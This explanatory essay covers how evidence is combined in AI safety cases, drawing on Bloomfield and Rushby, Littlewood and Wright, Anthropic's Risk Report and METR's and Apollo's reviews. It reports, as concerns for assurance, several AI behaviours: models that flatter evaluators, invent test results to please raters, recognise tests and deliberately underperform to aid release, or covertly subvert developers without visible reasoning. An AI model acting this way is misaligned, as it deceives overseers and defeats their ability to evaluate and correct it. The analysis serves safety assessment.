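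Multiplying doubts can also mislead when "10% doubt" is an assessor's overall probability that the claim is false. Suppose the assessor began with a 20% probability of a real trend, or odds of 1 to 4. A leg that lowers this to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, divides the odds by 2.25. Two independent legs of this strength leave 4.7% doubt, not the 1% that multiplying would give. In the earlier examples the developer began at 10%, so one or two legs that each leave 10% doubt contribute nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid the problem by defining the confidence from a leg as the share of all the concerns about the claim that the leg eliminates.

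### Legs that cover different ground

Multiplying the doubts about separate lines of evidence only makes sense when the lines support the same claim in different ways. Many safety arguments instead use complementary evidence, where each piece covers a part of the claim that the others do not.

Suppose 60% of the risk of evaluator manipulation comes from flattery and 40% from hidden errors. A sycophancy benchmark gives the developer 95% confidence that flattery has not increased, and a check of the model's programs gives 70% confidence about hidden errors. Bloomfield and Rushby would combine these as a weighted average:

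0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%

A developer who mistook the arguments about flattery and the programs for alternative legs, meaning separate arguments for the same claim, would multiply 5% doubt by 30% and report 98.5% confidence. This mistake is easy to make because people describe the four indicators as tests of one trend, though they mostly measure different things. The developer should focus on the programs, since raising confidence about flattery from 95% to 99% would add only 2.4 points to the average.

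Other arguments hold only if every step succeeds. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by Barrett and colleagues, who consider the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This claim rests on three others, the first of which is that the developer's monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. If any step fails, the function stays in service, so each step adds doubt. If the steps are independent, their confidences multiply, and three steps at 90% each give 73% overall. However the steps are related, the overall confidence is at least 70%.

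Multiplying the confidence in each claim gives unreasonably low figures for a long argument. With twenty independent claims at 95% each, confidence in the conclusion would be 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this calculation for every step, but now reserve it for cases like this one.

### When a second leg helps little or does harm

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) works out in detail how two lines of evidence, or "legs", combine when the same doubt affects both. The claim in its example is that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. In the testing leg, the system handles thousands of demands and an "oracle", the means of judging whether each response was right, detects no failures. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the software matches its specification.

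The testing leg depends on an oracle, which may miss failures if it is faulty. The verification leg depends on a specification, and software that matches a faulty specification may still be dangerous. Anyone who doubts the specification is likely to doubt the oracle too. To be cautious, Littlewood and Wright assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that any software passes verification against a faulty specification.

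In one example, an expert is 80% sure of the specification and 80% sure of the oracle, and thinks there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. If the two were independent, that chance would be 4%. Verification alone leaves 12% doubt in the safety claim, testing alone 7.4%, and both together 6.2%. Multiplying the first two figures would have given 0.9%, about a seventh of the correct figure.

Another example is more encouraging. Each leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and together they leave 4.5%, a little over a third as much. The expert is 65% sure of the specification and 50% sure of the oracle, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that both are wrong, which is less than the 17.5% that independence would imply. Putting larger values for that chance into Littlewood and Wright's formula, and keeping everything else the same, gives the other rows of this table:

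| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both legs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% | 13% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 13% | 9.1% |

The doubt after verification alone is 12% in every row, so the benefit of the second leg depends heavily on a number that cannot be determined from either leg alone. An expert who examined each leg separately would hardly notice the difference between the rows.

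Adding favorable evidence can even increase doubt. Suppose the expert in the first example believed that the oracle is wrong exactly when the specification is. By the same formula, successful testing alone would leave 8.8% doubt, and adding successful verification would raise it to 10.4%. Before the expert considers the tests, passing verification raises the probability of a faulty specification from 20% to 33%, because any software passes against a faulty specification but only half of systems would pass against a correct one. If the specification is faulty, so is the oracle, which makes the successful tests much weaker evidence than they seemed.

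Littlewood and Wright also found a more extreme case with testing alone. The expert begins 99.6% confident in the claim and expects the system to fail about once in 2,500 demands. That would mean about seven failures in 17,921 tests, but the oracle reports none. This is too good to be believable, so the expert's probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. A faulty oracle makes a faulty specification more likely, and the expert expects systems built to a faulty specification to fail often, so confidence in the claim falls to 66.8%.

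They found this case by searching for unusual combinations of beliefs, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. But the same reasoning applies to manipulation tests. If earlier models gave in to 5% of scripted objections and a new model gives in to none of 1,000, the new model may be much firmer, or it may have recognised the script. A perfect score on a second test with an equally recognisable script would make the second explanation more plausible, and the developer might reasonably become less confident than before.

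Littlewood and Wright count only one kind of error, accepting a false claim. They note that rejecting a true claim can also do harm but leave it out of their analysis, so their results show how much confidence a two-legged argument provides but don't establish how much confidence is enough.

### Answering doubts before calculating

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. They must answer each defeater, or show that it poses negligible risk and accept it as a remaining doubt. Only then do they estimate probabilities, so a high estimate cannot make up for a doubt they haven't addressed.

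Estimates of risk can mislead whether they are given in numbers or in words. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about how the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood "fair chance" differently, and the confusion contributed to the invasion's failure.

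When assessors do reach the numbers, they separate what a test measured from what it means. A measured claim might be that a model's cave rate did not rise on 500 questions. The useful claim would be that the model does not flatter people more than its predecessor. To check whether one supports the other, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as

log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)]

where C is the useful claim and E is the measured result. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it is 0 when the result is equally likely whether or not the useful claim is true.

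In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports an example from Anthropic of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model could score well on a test that counts refusals, even though it would be failing people in a crisis.

To combine alternative lines of evidence, or legs, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts about each leg, then multiply the resulting confidence by the assessors' confidence that the legs are diverse and independent. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessors are 90% confident that the two legs are independent enough, the final confidence is 89.5%.

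The cautious figure seems too harsh, because testing alone gave 95%. Under the Fréchet bound, confidence should not fall below that of the stronger leg, even if the legs are completely dependent. If the assessors doubt only that the legs are independent, a fairer estimate would be 90% of 99.5% plus 10% of 95%, or about 99%. The cautious figure makes more sense when they also doubt that the two legs together are enough to support the claim.

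Estimating the 90% is harder. A developer can measure how often two AI graders make the same mistake, but for whole legs of an argument it usually has only the assessors' opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying the calculation with different assumptions about dependence and investigating further if the answer changes the decision. In the earlier cost example, a developer should audit a model when the probability of a trend exceeds 4.9%. Two legs that each leave 10% of the concerns would together leave 1% if they were independent, which is below the threshold, but could leave up to 10% if they were not, which is above it. The developer should therefore find out how the legs are related before it skips the audit.

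### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

The most detailed recent example of such an argument is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It argues that Anthropic's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers do not want. The report considers far worse outcomes than flattery, but the structure of its argument would suit a case about evaluator manipulation.

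Some of its eight main claims are complementary, so strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. One covers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, another covers undiscovered severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and a third covers undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

Anthropic uses four alternative lines of evidence to assess the likelihood of undiscovered general misalignment. Experience with earlier models suggests that it is "unlikely", and experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced such misalignment, and "unlikely" given the results of its alignment assessment. From all four, it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely", a stronger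 rating than any of them has alone.

Whether that step is justified depends on how the legs are related. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If each figure is the share of concerns that a leg leaves, and the legs are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.09%. Without assuming independence, the Fréchet bound guarantees only that the remaining doubt is at most 10%. The actual figure is probably between the two, since the legs draw on different evidence but the same company judged them all.

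Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, adds that a model may recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly on it, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Anthropic's first main claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so test recognition could undermine the evidence about both what the models can do and what they are inclined to do. It is a shared source of doubt, like the faulty specification in Littlewood and Wright's example.

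In October, the independent evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

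The conclusion therefore rests mostly on one line of evidence. One strong line can support a claim, but this one weakens every time the models become more capable, even if nothing else changes. If the company has not strengthened the other lines by the time it has a more capable model, the safety case can fail for that model without any new evidence of misalignment.

The review was also not an independent leg of the safety case. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe arguments in which separate teams of experts analyse the same evidence without communicating. This can catch mistakes in reasoning, but not a misleading test result that both teams start from. METR's reviewers had also read Anthropic's reasoning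 first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a separate team's would be. Their objections are stronger evidence than their agreement because they had no part in building the case.

METR's earlier reviews relied on more than one kind of evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), limited model capabilities and past experience with earlier models helped offset a doubt about the evaluations. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

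The reversed burden is clearest in a third review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. A reviewer can reach this conclusion without believing that the risk is high, because the developer has to show that it is low.

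A safety case about evaluator manipulation could not rely on limited capabilities in the same way. Williams and colleagues produced targeted manipulation in a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and GPT-4o flattered its users long before models had the capabilities that worry METR. The developer would have to show that its training does not reward misleading people or that careful checks of the model's work find no sign of manipulation, preferably both.

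### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in autumn 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

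By November, OpenAI had made the idea part of its release process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows releases.

Conflicting evidence is the test of such a process. Before these changes, OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with conflicting self-harm results and promised to investigate them afterwards. A review that strictly applied the reversed burden would require the investigation before release.

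Disagreements of this kind will probably be common, because OpenAI relies on methods with different weaknesses. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, an article from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, summarises the company's account of three of these methods. Fixed tests allow comparisons between generations of models but cover only known problems. Observation of real use shows how models behave in the conditions that matter. In adversarial audits, AI agents search for hidden failures, but their findings depend on their methods and access and do not show how often a failure occurs in practice. OpenAI says the three together are more convincing than any one alone.

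Several lines of evidence are more convincing together mainly because they are complementary. If an audit finds that a model invents test results to please a rater, a clean record on fixed tests does not refute the finding, but observation of real use could show that the behavior is rare. Tests can also make a model look either better or worse than it is. As an example of the latter, OpenAI found that models that reason more about how a test works heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. An assessor who always assumed that tests make models look better would sometimes reject a sound model.

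Outside assessors will examine parts of OpenAI's argument. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether the company's models might covertly work against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
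- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Two of these four legs are linked, because the claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If a model could plan subversion without leaving visible reasoning, a clean record of internal use would mean much less. A defeater for the detection claim therefore weakens both. The claim about training is more independent, because Apollo can examine what the training rewarded without relying on how the model behaves when someone is watching. A case about evaluator manipulation could include a similar leg by checking whether raters gave high marks to answers that experts later found to be wrong.

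Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Readers should then be able to see which doubts remain, which they could not learn from a bare verdict that the model is safe. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised outside evaluators in September.
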